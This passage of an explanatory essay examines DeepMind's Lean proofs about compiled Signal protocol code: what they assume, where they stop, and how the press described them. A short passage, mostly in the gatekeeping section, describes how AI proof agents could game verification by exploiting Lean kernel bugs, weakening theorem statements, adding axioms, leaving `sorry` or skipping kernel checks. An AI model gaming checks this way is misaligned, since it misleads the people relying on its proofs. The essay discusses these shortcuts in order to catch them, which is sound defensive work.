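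Source code does have advantages for proofs. Safe Rust code normally can't change a piece of data through one reference while another part of the program is using it. A tool for verifying Rust can rely on this rule, but machine code has no such rule, and any store instruction can write to any address that the program may use. In the example, `str` could overwrite a key if `x0` held the wrong address, so a machine-code proof has to show that this doesn't happen. Such proofs, including those in *SafeJIT*, often use separation logic, which lets researchers state that two pieces of data occupy different parts of memory.

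A source-level proof can also cover many processors, provided that the compiler is correct for each of them. The DeepMind proofs cover one build. Compiling the same source with a newer compiler or different settings may produce a program that uses other registers or puts the instructions in another order. No theorem would cover that program until someone completed a proof about its bytes for the kernel to check. Many of the old proofs might be reusable, and the definitions of secrecy and authentication could stay the same.

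Leip uses `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text, to show how much two compiled versions of a function can differ. The RISC-V version in musl, a small C library, has 14 instructions. The x86 version that Leip's team had to verify has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps. It comes from glibc, the C library on most Linux computers, which contains several versions of `strcmp` and selects one when the program starts, depending on the processor. A theorem about such a program must therefore cover every version that glibc might select or assume a particular processor, as Leip's does.

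In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers compiled the libraries for RISC-V with musl. As Leip notes, they acknowledged that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM with glibc, and those builds are different programs. The DeepMind team's choice of AArch64 brings the harness closer to ordinary use, because nearly all current phones use that instruction set.

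### Where the rules for the processor come from

A proof about machine code can be correct, and Lean's kernel would accept it, even if the rules for the processor are wrong. Suppose the rule for `add` left the upper half of `x8` unchanged instead of filling it with zeros. If the program later used all of `x8` as an address, the model and a real chip could read different parts of memory.

Researchers can write the rules by hand from ARM's documentation or derive them from ARM's formal specification. Sammler, Hammond and colleagues point out in *Islaris* (2022) that verification of large systems has usually relied on handwritten rules. Those tend to be shorter and easier to use in proofs, but they cover only part of the instruction set. Islaris instead uses models that other researchers had derived automatically from ARM's specification, which are much more complete but also much more complicated.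 An instruction that looks like a single addition can involve checks of the processor's mode and settings, so Islaris first simplifies each instruction for the situation in which the program uses it.

*Lift off* (2023) provides some evidence that deriving the rules is worthwhile. It presents ASLp, a tool that extracts rules for almost all integer, control-flow, memory and vector instructions from ARM's official files. A comparison with Remill and RetDec, two existing tools that translate machine code for analysis, revealed major and minor bugs in those tools' output.

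Whichever method they choose, researchers can also test the rules on a real chip by setting the registers to random values, executing an instruction, and comparing the result with the model's prediction. This would quickly expose the mistake with the upper half of `x8`. It could miss an error that occurs only for a few unusual values, since random values are unlikely to include them.

Chaudhuri and colleagues list the definition of the processor as trusted, along with the security specifications. Lean's kernel checks that the proofs follow from this definition, but it can't check that the definition matches an actual ARM chip. The definition doesn't have to include the whole instruction set, but it has to be right for the instructions that the harness can execute.

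### Memory, the kernel and other threads

A machine-code model can represent some attacks that a model of the protocol can't. When a program calls a function, the processor has to know where to continue afterwards, and the program often keeps this return address in memory. Suppose a function copies a 40-byte value from an attacker's message into a 32-byte space, and a return address is stored immediately after that space. The last eight bytes of the value overwrite the return address, so when the function finishes, the processor jumps to an address the attacker chose. The machine model includes this jump, and the program's behavior then no longer matches the abstract protocol, which has no return addresses to overwrite. A proof that the program always matches the protocol therefore has to rule out this attack in all the code it covers.

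Rust's checks prevent most mistakes of this kind, but programmers can turn off some of the checks by marking code as unsafe, for instance to call functions written in C. A machine-code proof covers safe and unsafe Rust in the same way, because both are compiled to ordinary instructions.

The model also needs rules for system calls, which describe Linux rather than ARM. After a `read`, the program's memory may contain any bytes the attacker chooses, and there may be fewer of them than the program asked for, or none. If the rule said that `read` always delivers a complete message, a proof could miss a bug that occurs when a message arrives in two pieces. The kernel can also refuse a request for more memory. Leip's theorem assumes it doesn't, so the theorem doesn't cover runs in which the computer has run out of memory.

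Leip also assumes that nothing outside the program interferes with it. On a normal computer, a debugger can change another program's memory, and so can malware with enough privileges. If an attacker changes the stored message number between the `ldr` and the `str`, the three instructions no longer add 1 to the number in memory.

The same thing can happen within a program that has several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time and share memory. Suppose two threads both run the three instructions when the message number is 6. Both may load 6, add 1 and store 7, so the program gives two messages the same number. On ARM, one processor core's writes may also reach another core in a different order from the one in which they happened. Leip's model covers only single-threaded programs. A model that executes one instruction after another can't represent either problem,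 so a theorem based on it doesn't apply to a program that uses the same functions from several threads without coordinating them.

### Where the proofs stop

In their announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri describe Signal's core protections as verified "down to machine instructions". This is true of the code that carries out the protocol, but the proofs rely on specifications for the primitives.

To be useful in a machine-code proof, the specification of an encryption function has to include something like the following:

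- The function reads a key and a message from given addresses and writes the ciphertext to another.
- It returns to the place from which the program called it.
- It leaves the rest of the program's memory alone, apart from its own working space.
- It restores the registers that the caller still needs.

Only the first item is about cryptography. The others are about ordinary programming, and code for a sound cipher can still violate them. For example, if the encryption function wrote eight bytes too many, it might overwrite the chain key stored next to the ciphertext. The theorem's assumption about the function would then be false, even though the cipher itself would be no weaker. Anyone relying on the theorem therefore has to trust both the mathematics of the primitives and the code that implements them.

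Other researchers have verified implementations of several primitives. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) cites machine-checked work on Curve25519, on the hash function SHA-3, on OpenSSL's code for the authentication method HMAC, and on Kyber. According to Cryspen, its Rust implementation of ML-KEM, which Signal uses in SPQR, has proofs that it computes the right results and doesn't crash with an error. Signal's design required ML-KEM to process its data in pieces, so Cryspen wrote a new interface for it.

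A proof about a primitive can replace an assumption in the DeepMind theorems only if it covers the same code and establishes what the specification states, in terms that the Lean proof can use. Cryspen's proofs, for example, are about Rust source code, while the harness contains the compiled version. Combining the two would require either trusting the compiler for that part of the file or proving that the compiled function behaves as its source code does.

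Key generation is also outside the proofs, as both *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* and EconoTimes report. To make a key pair, a program gets random bytes from the operating system, turns them into a private key and computes the public key. A theorem about the handshake or the ratchets depends on this working, because the symbolic and computational models both assume that the attacker can't simply guess a new private key.

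In 2006 a developer of Debian, a version of Linux, removed code from OpenSSL because a testing tool had produced warnings about it. That code had supplied most of the randomness for new keys. For the next two years, the only varying input to the random number generator was the number that Linux gives each running program, which had at most 32,768 possible values, so an attacker could generate all the possible keys of a given type in advance and look for a match. The encryption and the protocols that used those keys were unaffected, and theorems that assumed random keys would still have been correct.

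### Timing, power and speculation

A careless programmer might check the 8-byte tag that protects a Signal message against forgery as follows:

```
for i from 0 to 7:
    if received[i] ≠ correct[i]: return false
return true
```

This always gives the right answer, but it stops at the first wrong byte, so a tag with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who can measure the difference tries all 256 values for the first byte, keeps the slowest, and does the same for each remaining byte. This takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 attempts, while trying every possible tag would take 2^64. Network delays make the differences hard to measure, though repeating each attempt many times helps. libsignal's source code avoids the problem by always comparing all the bytes.

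The rule for `add` changes only the program counter and a register, and doesn't include how long the instruction takes. In a model made of such rules, the careless comparison and the safe one are equivalent, because they return the same answer for every pair of tags. Any theorem about the program's output is therefore true of both or neither, so a model that describes only registers and memory can't rule out timing attacks, however accurate it is.

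To cover timing, researchers usually make the model record what an attacker might be able to measure. Most don't try to predict the time in nanoseconds, because it depends on the chip and on whatever else it is doing. They record each jump that the program takes and each memory address that it uses. The code is constant-time if these records don't depend on any secret:

```
same public data, secrets s and s′   ⟹   record(s) = record(s′)
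```

The careless comparison does not meet this condition, because if the correct tag starts with a different byte, the loop may stop at a different point, which changes the record. The condition compares two runs of the program, whereas most proofs about programs cover one run at a time.

*Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025), by Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues, presents a logic for such comparisons. They used it to prove constant-time behavior for routines in s2n-bignum, Amazon's library of large-number arithmetic for cryptography, and to prove that fast routines give the same results as simpler versions that are easier to verify. Nasrabadi, whose thesis was publicly examined in March 2026, also addresses side channels in her work on the machine code of protocols. Both projects deal with a kind of leak that DeepMind's theorems leave out, but neither proves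 what DeepMind proved about Signal.

Machine code is a good place to prove constant-time behavior because a compiler can undo a programmer's precautions. If the programmer writes a calculation that avoids a jump, the compiler may insert one anyway to make the code faster. Cryspen also proved "secret independence" for its ML-KEM code, a source-level property meant to prevent timing leaks. The DeepMind team did not address whether the compiled code in the harness still has this property.

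Even a constant-time proof depends on what the processor model records. On some processors, the time a division takes depends on the numbers being divided, so a program can leak a secret through a division even if none of its jumps or memory addresses depend on that secret. In *KyberSlash* (2024), Bernstein and colleagues used such timing differences to recover keys from some implementations of Kyber. Whether an implementation was vulnerable depended partly on the compiler, since many compilers replace division by a fixed number with multiplication.

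Speculative execution causes a different problem. When a processor reaches a conditional jump before the condition has been computed, it predicts the outcome and keeps executing. Suppose a program checks that a position is less than 32 before it reads from a 32-byte table. If the processor wrongly predicts that the check will succeed, it may read a secret stored beyond the table and use it to choose another address to load. When the processor detects the mistake, it restores its registers, but the loaded data stays in the cache, a small, fast copy of recently used memory. An attacker who shares the processor can find out which address was loaded by timing his own reads. Researchers published this attack, called Spectre, in 2018. In a model that executes instructions strictly in order, the check fails and the program never reads the secret. A model that covers Spectre has to include the instructions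 that the processor starts and then abandons.

Power consumption is even harder to separate from the chip, because the current depends on which bits change and on how the manufacturer built the circuits. An attacker usually needs equipment near the device to measure the current. The Hertzbleed attack of 2022 did not, because some processors slow down when they use too much power. The attackers could therefore observe differences in power as differences in time, even over a network. They targeted code written to be constant-time.

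### Keys that stay in memory

Forward secrecy requires the phone to delete a message key after using it. In a model of the protocol, deleting a key removes it from the phone's state. In a compiled program, the key is 32 bytes at some address, and there may be more than one copy. When Rust code moves a value from one variable to another, the compiled program may copy the bytes and leave the originals in place. A function can also leave part of a key in a register or in its working space. When a program frees memory, the bytes normally stay there until something overwrites them.

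Programmers can overwrite keys with zeros, but here too the compiler may interfere. If the program never reads those bytes again, the zeros don't affect its results, and compilers routinely remove such writes to save time. Cryptographic libraries use special instructions to the compiler to prevent this. A proof about the machine code can show that the write is still there, if someone has stated that as a property to prove.

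What forward secrecy means for the harness therefore depends on what the attacker gets under the Lean definition of theft. If he gets only the session records that the program keeps, a forgotten copy of a key elsewhere in memory doesn't affect the theorem. If he gets all of the program's memory and every register, a forgotten copy of an old message key would make the theorem false. Both definitions describe real thefts. Someone who copies the storage of a phone that is switched off gets the saved records, but malware that reads the memory of a running program also gets any forgotten copies.

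## What a reader has to trust, and how the specification was tested

AI agents wrote the 6.5 million lines of proof, and Lean's kernel checked them. The kernel can't detect a mistake in what it takes as given. The trusted base is everything that the proofs don't check but that has to be right for the theorems to mean what they appear to mean.

Of the 26,000 trusted lines, about 18,000 are specifications and definitions and about 8,000 are machine-code semantics (the rules for what each processor instruction does), according to anoni.net's *Signal 協定一對一對話的機器檢查證明與美國大陪審團傳票*, which cites the team's paper. Readers also have to trust Lean's kernel, the axioms the proofs start from, and whatever tool copied the compiled harness into Lean.

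| What the reader trusts | A mistake that the kernel would not notice |
|---|---|
| Specifications and definitions | The definition of a stolen state leaves out the stored keys of late messages |
| Machine-code semantics | The rule for comparing two numbers is wrong for negative ones, so the model takes a different jump from a real chip |
| Axioms | Two axioms contradict each other, so any statement follows |
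| Lean's kernel | A bug makes the kernel accept a proof of a false statement |
| The tool that copies the harness into Lean | It puts a table of data at the wrong address |

The Rust compiler is not in the table because the theorems are about its output. Leip gives this as one reason verifying compiled programs greatly reduces the trusted base.

Lean can reason about the harness only after a tool puts the file's bytes into a Lean definition. Besides instructions, the file contains data and a header that specifies where in memory everything goes. If the tool misread the header, the theorems would be about a different program from the one in the file. None of the press accounts describes the tool, but anyone can check part of its work by writing the bytes back out of Lean and comparing them with the file. They can also check that the file came from libsignal by compiling the same version with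 the same compiler and settings and comparing the bytes.

### The axioms and the kernel

An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses only three standard axioms, but anyone can add more:

```lean
axiom shortcut : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := shortcut

#print axioms wrong     -- lists "shortcut"
```

The kernel accepts `wrong` because it follows from `shortcut`. The command in the last line lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. It also reveals any use of `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, and any step that Lean settled by running compiled code. Using compiled code means that the reader must also trust Lean's compiler, but it is tempting in proofs about machine code because long calculations are much slower inside the kernel. A reader of the Signal proofs should therefore run this command on each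 of the ten theorems.

A bug in the kernel is harder to spot. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in 2026 in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other Lean proof checkers, after AI models had become very good at finding bugs. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof it was supposed to. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone told it to. If one did, a false step in 6.5 million unread lines would be easy to miss.

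Breitner recommends exporting a proof and running it through several checkers, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. A public comparison now includes 36 checkers. Breitner's own, con-leche, is formally verified, and people used it in November to check the new proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If several such checkers accept the Signal proofs, a kernel bug will be among the least likely reasons for the theorems to be wrong.

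### Reading 26,000 lines

The commenter on Schneier's post who asked who would read six million lines also estimated that a 350-page paperback has about 10,000 lines. At that rate, the proofs would fill 650 paperbacks, and the lines a reader has to trust would fill fewer than three. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, but the specification is in the trusted lines, and Ganglani (2026) points out in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* that a wrong specification would make the proof worthless.

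Those three take much longer to read than novels, because a single wrong symbol can change what a theorem means. Mathematicians have begun to face the same problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, fewer than a third as many as in the Signal specifications. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

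According to Xena, the best evidence that this statement is right is that an AI system proved it. A wrong definition would probably have made the statement false and therefore unprovable. Xena gives a smaller example in which someone tries to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "if *n* is at least 3, the sum of two *n*th powers of natural numbers is never itself such a power". This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it, but anyone who tries to prove it will fail and may then notice the mistake.

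The same thing happens with some mistakes in the Signal project. If the rule for the `add` instruction subtracted, the harness would behave wrongly in the model, and the agents could not prove that it follows the protocol. The finished proofs are therefore some evidence that the processor rules are right, at least for common instructions and ordinary values. They are weaker evidence that the definitions of security are right, because a mistake in a definition can also make a theorem easier to prove.

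This invented definition contains such a mistake. It is meant for a theorem about forward secrecy, where the attacker steals a phone's contents only after the key to a message is gone:

```lean
/-- Every theft happened after both phones had deleted the key. -/
def OnlyLateThefts (thefts : List Nat) (alice bob : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ t ∈ thefts, t < alice ∧ bob < t
```

Here `alice` and `bob` are the times when the two phones deleted the key, and `thefts` lists the times when the attacker copied a phone. The comment is right, but the first comparison is backwards and should be `alice < t`. Alice's phone deletes the key after encrypting the message, and Bob's phone deletes it later, after decrypting the message. No theft can come both before Alice's deletion and after Bob's, so the condition holds only if the list is empty.

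A theorem that assumes `OnlyLateThefts` and concludes that the attacker can't learn the key could still be true, and the kernel would accept its proof, but the theorem would cover only conversations in which nobody steals anything. It could even be true of a program that saves a copy of each key in another file before deleting the original, although a thief could then read every old message.

One more line exposes the mistake:

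```lean
example : OnlyLateThefts [9] 3 5 := by simp [OnlyLateThefts]
```

This line states that a theft at time 9 is late enough if the phones deleted the key at times 3 and 5. Lean rejects it under the wrong definition and accepts it under the right one. Tests like this take little effort, but someone has to think of a case that the definition might get wrong.

More automated checking of the proof would not help. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny Lean files, including five that appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and one that treats 1 as a prime number. Three of the files use misleading definitions or types. Those three passed every automated check, including one by a separate kernel written in Rust, and only reading the statements and definitions revealed the problem. Sonny is a pseudonym, but anyone can rerun the files.

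### Who wrote the specifications and who checked them

According to DeepMind's announcement, as Schneier quotes it, researchers worked with several AI models to turn Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every specification. Agents then wrote the proofs. Afterwards, agents audited the proofs and marked the places that a person needed to check again.

The human review is important because an AI model that writes both the specification and the proof can get the goal wrong and then prove the wrong thing. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an engineer at Anthropic had an AI model formalize one of the company's software kits, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They accept that the bugs were real but argue that a run like this doesn't yet show whether the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own formal model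 and specification. In their view, now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is deciding what to prove and what to assume.

It's hard to tell from the announcement how thorough DeepMind's review was. One expert reading all 26,000 trusted lines during the four-week project would have had to read 1,300 lines each working day. The quoted passage mentions review of the specifications of Signal's security goals, but not of the processor rules. Reviewing AI-written specifications is also difficult because a model usually writes the comments too. In the invented example, a tired reviewer could read the correct English sentence and miss the reversed sign below it.

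A separate stage, which Chaudhuri and colleagues call gatekeeping, decides which proofs to accept. The press accounts don't list the individual checks, but a gate that admits only proofs of the approved specification has to stop several shortcuts:

- An agent changes the theorem's statement, or a definition that the statement uses, and proves the easier version.
- An agent adds an axiom or leaves a `sorry` in place.
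- An agent gets Lean to store a theorem without sending it through the kernel.

Sonny's files include an example of the last shortcut. Lean's ordinary build command reported success on the file. Only a replay, which sends the stored proofs through the kernel again, rejected it. A gate therefore can't rely on a successful build alone. Even a perfect gate would let `OnlyLateThefts` through if the reviewers had approved it, because the gate would treat the definition as part of the correct specification.

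The announcement says that the places marked for a second look made up "just one percent of the codebase" and that Lean automatically checks the rest. This suggests that the marked places were mainly definitions and theorem statements, whose meaning Lean can't check. But neither EconoTimes nor *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* says which lines the agents marked. One percent of 6.5 million lines is 65,000, more than twice the 26,000 lines in the trusted base. One percent of the "over three million" lines in the description of Kohli and Chaudhuri's web page is about 30,000, which is much closer. The figures don't show whether the marked lines and the trusted lines are the same.

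A short program can find the definitions that matter, so readers don't have to rely on the agents to find them. It starts from a theorem's statement and lists every definition the statement uses, then every definition those use, and so on. In the classification of finite simple groups, the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines, but only about 5,600 of them contain the relevant definitions. For a Signal theorem, a person has to read everything such a program lists, whether or not an agent marked it.

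### Two old bugs

The DeepMind team found no new flaws in the code it verified. We would expect this if the code is good, but a specification too weak to reveal flaws would give the same result. To distinguish the two cases, the team put two long-fixed libsignal bugs back into isolated copies of the code.

Antipov describes two bugs, a retained insecure session state and a faulty check of a public key. Both are failures to reject something. Ordinary use often doesn't reveal such failures, because phones that follow the protocol send nothing that needs rejecting. EconoTimes doesn't name the symbolic theorems that the bugs violated.

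The WIRED article that Schneier quotes says the old versions "could not be formally verified". EconoTimes and VPNLab.io report a stronger result, that the agents proved both versions insecure. For a theorem about SK, the key that the handshake produces, the difference looks roughly like this:

```
secure:    for every run r of the program,
           if r meets the theorem's conditions,
           the attacker does not learn SK in r

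insecure:  there is a run r of the old program
           that meets the theorem's conditions
           and in which the attacker learns SK
```

If agents can't prove the first statement, it may be false, or true but too hard for them to prove. To prove the second, they have to show that a successful attack exists.

Such a proof is also evidence about the specification. The attack has to meet all of the theorem's conditions, such as authentic identity keys and no excluded thefts. If those conditions contradicted each other, no run could meet them, and nobody could prove any program insecure. The test therefore rules out, in these two cases and at least for the old programs, a theorem that is true only because its conditions can never be met. It also shows that the two theorems are strong enough to exclude these bugs.

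The test might still have missed the mistake in `OnlyLateThefts`. An attacker who exploits a faulty check of a public key may not need to steal anything, and a run without thefts meets both the wrong condition and the right one. A better test for that definition would be a program that secretly keeps old keys. If the agents could still prove forward secrecy for it, the team would know the definition was wrong.

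The two bugs also tested only part of the specification. The computational theorems, which cover forward secrecy and post-compromise security, have their own definitions, including the attacker's advantage and the rules of each game. EconoTimes mentions no bug that violated one of those theorems. If each bug violated just one theorem, at least eight of the ten theorems were not tested this way.

Two successes are a small sample. A specification that excludes only half of all serious bugs would exclude both of two randomly chosen ones a quarter of the time. The team chose these bugs and already knew what was wrong, so they were not a random sample. The people and models that wrote the specification may also have had information about the bugs, since libsignal's source code and its past changes are public.

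Software engineers have a more demanding method called mutation testing. They make many small changes to a program, such as reversing a comparison or removing a function call, and see which changes their tests fail to detect. Someone could change the harness in the same way and see which changes still let the agents prove all ten theorems. Each of those changes would be either harmless or a sign of a gap in the specification. This would take a lot of work, because every altered program needs new proofs for the parts that the change affects. But it would test many more of the definitions, without anyone having to know in advance where the bugs are.

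### Checking by outsiders

Google has published the specifications and proofs on GitHub. *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* reports that anoni.net could find no reproduction by other researchers as of 14 November, four days after the release. No report of a complete rebuild or an independent audit seems to have appeared by early December. Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, said that the work "gives us even greater confidence" in the code's privacy guarantees. Kret knows the code well, but he was endorsing the work rather than reporting an audit of it.

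An ordinary laptop is unlikely to have enough memory to rebuild the Signal proofs. When Anthropic asked Xena to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Xena's own machine quickly ran out of memory. Xena refused to make any claims about the proof before seeing it compile, so Anthropic gave Xena temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough. The Signal proofs are half as long and may need less memory. Xena also ran Anthropic's code in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, because building a Lean project can run code that nobody has read.

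Until an outsider does this, people who rely on the theorems are trusting both the kernel and Google's statement that it accepted the proofs. They have good reason to believe the statement, because anyone with a large enough machine could expose a false claim.

A successful rebuild would confirm that the proofs establish the Lean statements. An auditor would then have to compare those statements with what DeepMind announced. Xena illustrates the need for this comparison with OpenAI's October release of about 290 mathematical results with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily have assumed so.

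Another way to check the definitions is to have a different team write its own. The first stage of Beneficial AI Foundation's Signal Shot project is to define the protocol, the attacker and the security properties for PQXDH, the Double Ratchet and SPQR. Reviewers could then read most carefully the lines where the two teams' definitions differ. The foundation also works in Lean, so someone could translate the two models into common terms and try to prove that one team's version of forward secrecy implies the other's. If DeepMind's version had a mistake like the one in `OnlyLateThefts` and the foundation's did not, that proof would fail.

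## What the theorems leave out, and how far they carry over

Alice sends her lunch message with the Signal app, not the harness. The app contains libsignal and a great deal of other code, and it relies on Signal's servers for more than passing on ciphertext.

### Groups, hidden senders, servers and apps

Chaudhuri and colleagues leave group messaging for future work, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*. In a Signal group, each member's phone makes a sender key and sends it to the others in one-to-one messages. The phone then encrypts each group message once instead of once per member. The message keys come from a chain, as in the simpler half of the Double Ratchet, but the chain uses no fresh Diffie–Hellman secrets. A thief who copies a sender key can therefore read that member's group messages until the phone makes a new key. The phone also has to make a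 new key when someone leaves the group, or the former member could keep decrypting messages.

Group chats also need rules about membership. Rösler, Mainka and Schwenk found in *More is Less* (2018) that anyone who knew a Signal group's secret ID and one member's phone number could add themselves to the group. The attack didn't break any message's encryption. Signal has since replaced that group system.

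Sealed sender hides from Signal's servers who sent a message. Alice's phone puts her name inside an extra layer of encryption that only Bob's phone can open, and uploads the result without logging in as Alice. None of the press accounts mentions this feature, and none of the four guarantees covers hiding who talks to whom. The servers may still be able to work out the sender. Martiny and colleagues showed in *Improving Signal's Sealed Sender* (2021) that, because Bob's phone automatically sends delivery receipts, the server could link two people after as few as five messages by watching who received something just after Bob did.

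The press accounts don't mention Signal's server-side protocols either. The attacker in the theorems already runs the servers, so the secrecy of a message doesn't depend on server code as long as the identity keys are authentic. The privacy of Alice's address book and control of her account can depend on it. Contact discovery tells Alice which people in her address book use Signal, and it runs in an enclave, a part of the server's processor that even the operator isn't supposed to be able to read. A flaw in the enclave could expose her address book. Registration ties an account to a phone number. In 2022, attackers broke into Twilio, which delivered Signal's verification codes, and could have registered about 1,900 users' numbers on phones of their own. They would not have gotten old messages, but they could have written to people in the victim's name, and the only warning would have been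 a changed safety number.

The rest of the Android and iOS apps stores and displays messages, makes calls and decides whom to send messages to. In 2019 Natalie Silvanovich, a security researcher at Google, found that a caller with a modified app could make Signal on Android answer a call by itself. Until a fix in 2021, the Android app also occasionally sent pictures, properly encrypted, to the wrong contact.

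Malware that reads Bob's screen gets the lunch message, whatever anyone has proved about the ratchets. A commenter under Schneier's post was right to warn about this but went too far in writing, "If you don't have end-point security, you've got worse than nothing." Encryption still helps against an internet provider, which can easily copy Alice's traffic but can't so easily put malware on her phone. Another commenter, Clive Robinson, would do the encryption on a separate device that the networked phone can't read, though he admits that people won't because it is inconvenient.

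Side channels, key generation and the use of several devices are also outside the theorems, as earlier sections describe.

### From the harness to a phone

According to VPNLab.io, the team expects the results to carry over to the phone apps only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged.

"Unchanged" can refer only to the source code. The harness is a program compiled for 64-bit ARM Linux, while an app contains libsignal as a component compiled for Android or iOS and called from other languages, so the compiled bytes will differ even if the Rust source is identical. The expectation therefore depends on the two builds behaving alike, and for many bugs this is a good argument. If libsignal's source left out a signature check, every build would lack it, and the proof about the harness would have failed. The argument is weaker for a compiler bug that affects only the iOS build, and it doesn't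 cover mistakes in the app's own code.

Turning the expectation into a theorem would take a statement of roughly this shape:

```
    the library in the app behaves like the library in the harness
    the app's own code uses the library correctly
    nothing else in the app alters the library's memory
⟹  the app follows the protocol
```

For the first line, someone would have to prove either that the two compiled versions are equivalent or that the app's version itself has the required properties. Each app release may contain a newer libsignal than version 0.105.4, so the proof would need regular updating.

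The second line concerns code that the DeepMind team didn't examine. An app keeps the session records and hands them to libsignal when a message arrives. If the app restored an old copy of those records, keys that the phone had deleted would exist again, and forward secrecy would fail for the messages they protect. The app also has to prevent two threads from updating one session at once. Both requirements apply to code in Kotlin, Java or Swift, so a proof has to connect the behavior of that code to the behavior of compiled Rust. Nasrabadi's thesis lists interactions between languages among the problems it tackles for protocol code.

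The third line is easy to overlook because the harness theorem already covers it. A binary-level proof about a whole program has to account for everything the program does to its memory. But a phone app also loads code for video calls and for opening pictures, and libsignal shares memory with that code. A faulty write by a picture decoder could change a session key. A proof would have to rule that out, or the app's developers would have to run libsignal in a separate process.

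A theorem of this kind would still need assumptions about Android or iOS instead of Linux. Alice would also want to know that her installed app is the one the theorem covers. Signal publishes instructions for rebuilding the Android app and comparing the result with the version in Google's store. This is much harder on an iPhone because Apple encrypts the apps it distributes.

### WhatsApp and Google Messages

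WhatsApp uses the Signal protocol in its own software, and its owner, Meta, does not publish the source code. VPNLab.io concludes that the proof "says nothing new about WhatsApp". That is right about WhatsApp's program, since every DeepMind theorem would still be true if WhatsApp skipped a signature check.

The theorems about the abstract protocol might be partly reusable. They apply to any program that follows that protocol, so Meta could try to prove that WhatsApp does. WhatsApp would first have to use the same protocol, including PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet, and the press accounts don't establish that it does. Groups would still need separate work. In their 2018 paper, Rösler and colleagues found that someone who controlled WhatsApp's servers could add a member to a group, and a proof about one-to-one sessions doesn't cover that attack.

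None of the accounts reports that the team examined the code of Google Messages, although the proofs come from the same company and DeepMind's announcement names the app, beside Signal, as one that the protocol protects. An app can also use the protocol without containing libsignal. Some Google Messages conversations may not use the Signal protocol. The app uses RCS, the successor to SMS, and in 2025 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, chose a different protocol, Messaging Layer Security, for encrypted RCS messages between apps from different companies. Neither the machine-level theorems nor the theorems about the design apply to conversations encrypted that way.

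### What people said about the result

VPNLab.io links to a 9to5Mac article headlined "Google DeepMind analysis proves Signal and WhatsApp encryption is secure", which is the least accurate of these descriptions. The WhatsApp part is wrong, and "secure" without conditions includes the ciphers themselves, whose security the proofs assume.

The WIRED article that Schneier quotes is worded more carefully. It says the researchers proved "a number of" the protocol's key guarantees, which is true. It also calls the work further validation of the cryptography behind Signal, Google Messages and WhatsApp. That is defensible if "cryptography" means the design the three apps share, but most readers will probably take it to mean the apps themselves.

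Two weeks later, Ferreira (2026) published *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. The headline is too broad, because people can only prove specific statements about a protocol and it doesn't identify any. It is also too narrow, because it leaves out the compiled code, which is the unusual part of the work. EconoTimes covered both points by writing in its headline that DeepMind had verified "a Compiled Signal Harness". That is the best of these headlines, though few people outside the field will know what a harness is.

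Ganglani warned the day after the announcement that the headlines would be wrong and that the proof does not mean "zero bugs". He describes the result as showing that bugs in one library don't break a particular set of written rules. This is close, but it still overstates the result, since the proofs leave out the library's key generation and assume the primitives' code is correct. His opening also overstates it by telling WhatsApp users that an AI has just audited the math behind their chats.

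DeepMind's statements vary in precision. The description of Kohli and Chaudhuri's page refers to "the core cryptographic protections in Signal", and a reader could easily take "Signal" to mean the app. The technical report's abstract is precise, naming libsignal and giving the size of the trusted part. The report's introduction says that a proof of this kind "rules out every bug or attack that would violate those properties". This is true of the properties as Lean states them, but not if Alice takes the property to be that nobody can read her messages, because an attacker might get a key by timing her phone's computations.

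The abstract also suggests that AI can make verification practical for real-world systems. Google told WIRED that the method is computationally demanding, and Swarat Chaudhuri said there is "a long distance to go" before it scales to all software. These caveats don't contradict the abstract, but they are a better guide to what will happen to the rest of the Signal app in the near future.

Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, claimed only "even greater confidence", not that anyone had proved the app secure. He was already confident, partly because of Cryspen's earlier proofs about SPQR. New evidence about one program built from the library is a good reason to trust the library more.

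### The claim to be first

VPNLab.io paraphrases DeepMind as saying that nobody had formally verified an implementation of a widely deployed cryptographic protocol before, with or without AI. Chaudhuri and colleagues word the claim differently, writing that theirs are the first proofs to connect "protocol-level security guarantees to the unmodified code" of a widely used implementation.

The wide version of the claim is hard to defend. In 2013 Bhargavan, Fournet and colleagues presented miTLS, an implementation of TLS with machine-checked proofs of security. TLS protects web traffic and was as widely deployed as any protocol in the world. *Continuous Formal Verification of Amazon s2n* (Chudnov et al., 2018) describes proofs about a TLS library that Amazon already used in many of its services. Those proofs covered only parts of the library, but DeepMind's proofs are also partial. Cryspen had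 even verified part of Signal's own code.

Most of these examples don't contradict the narrow version, because each lacks something that version requires. The miTLS team wrote a new program for the purpose instead of working with code that people already used. The s2n proofs covered code in use and showed, for example, that the handshake code takes its steps in a permitted order, but they didn't show that an attacker can't learn the key.

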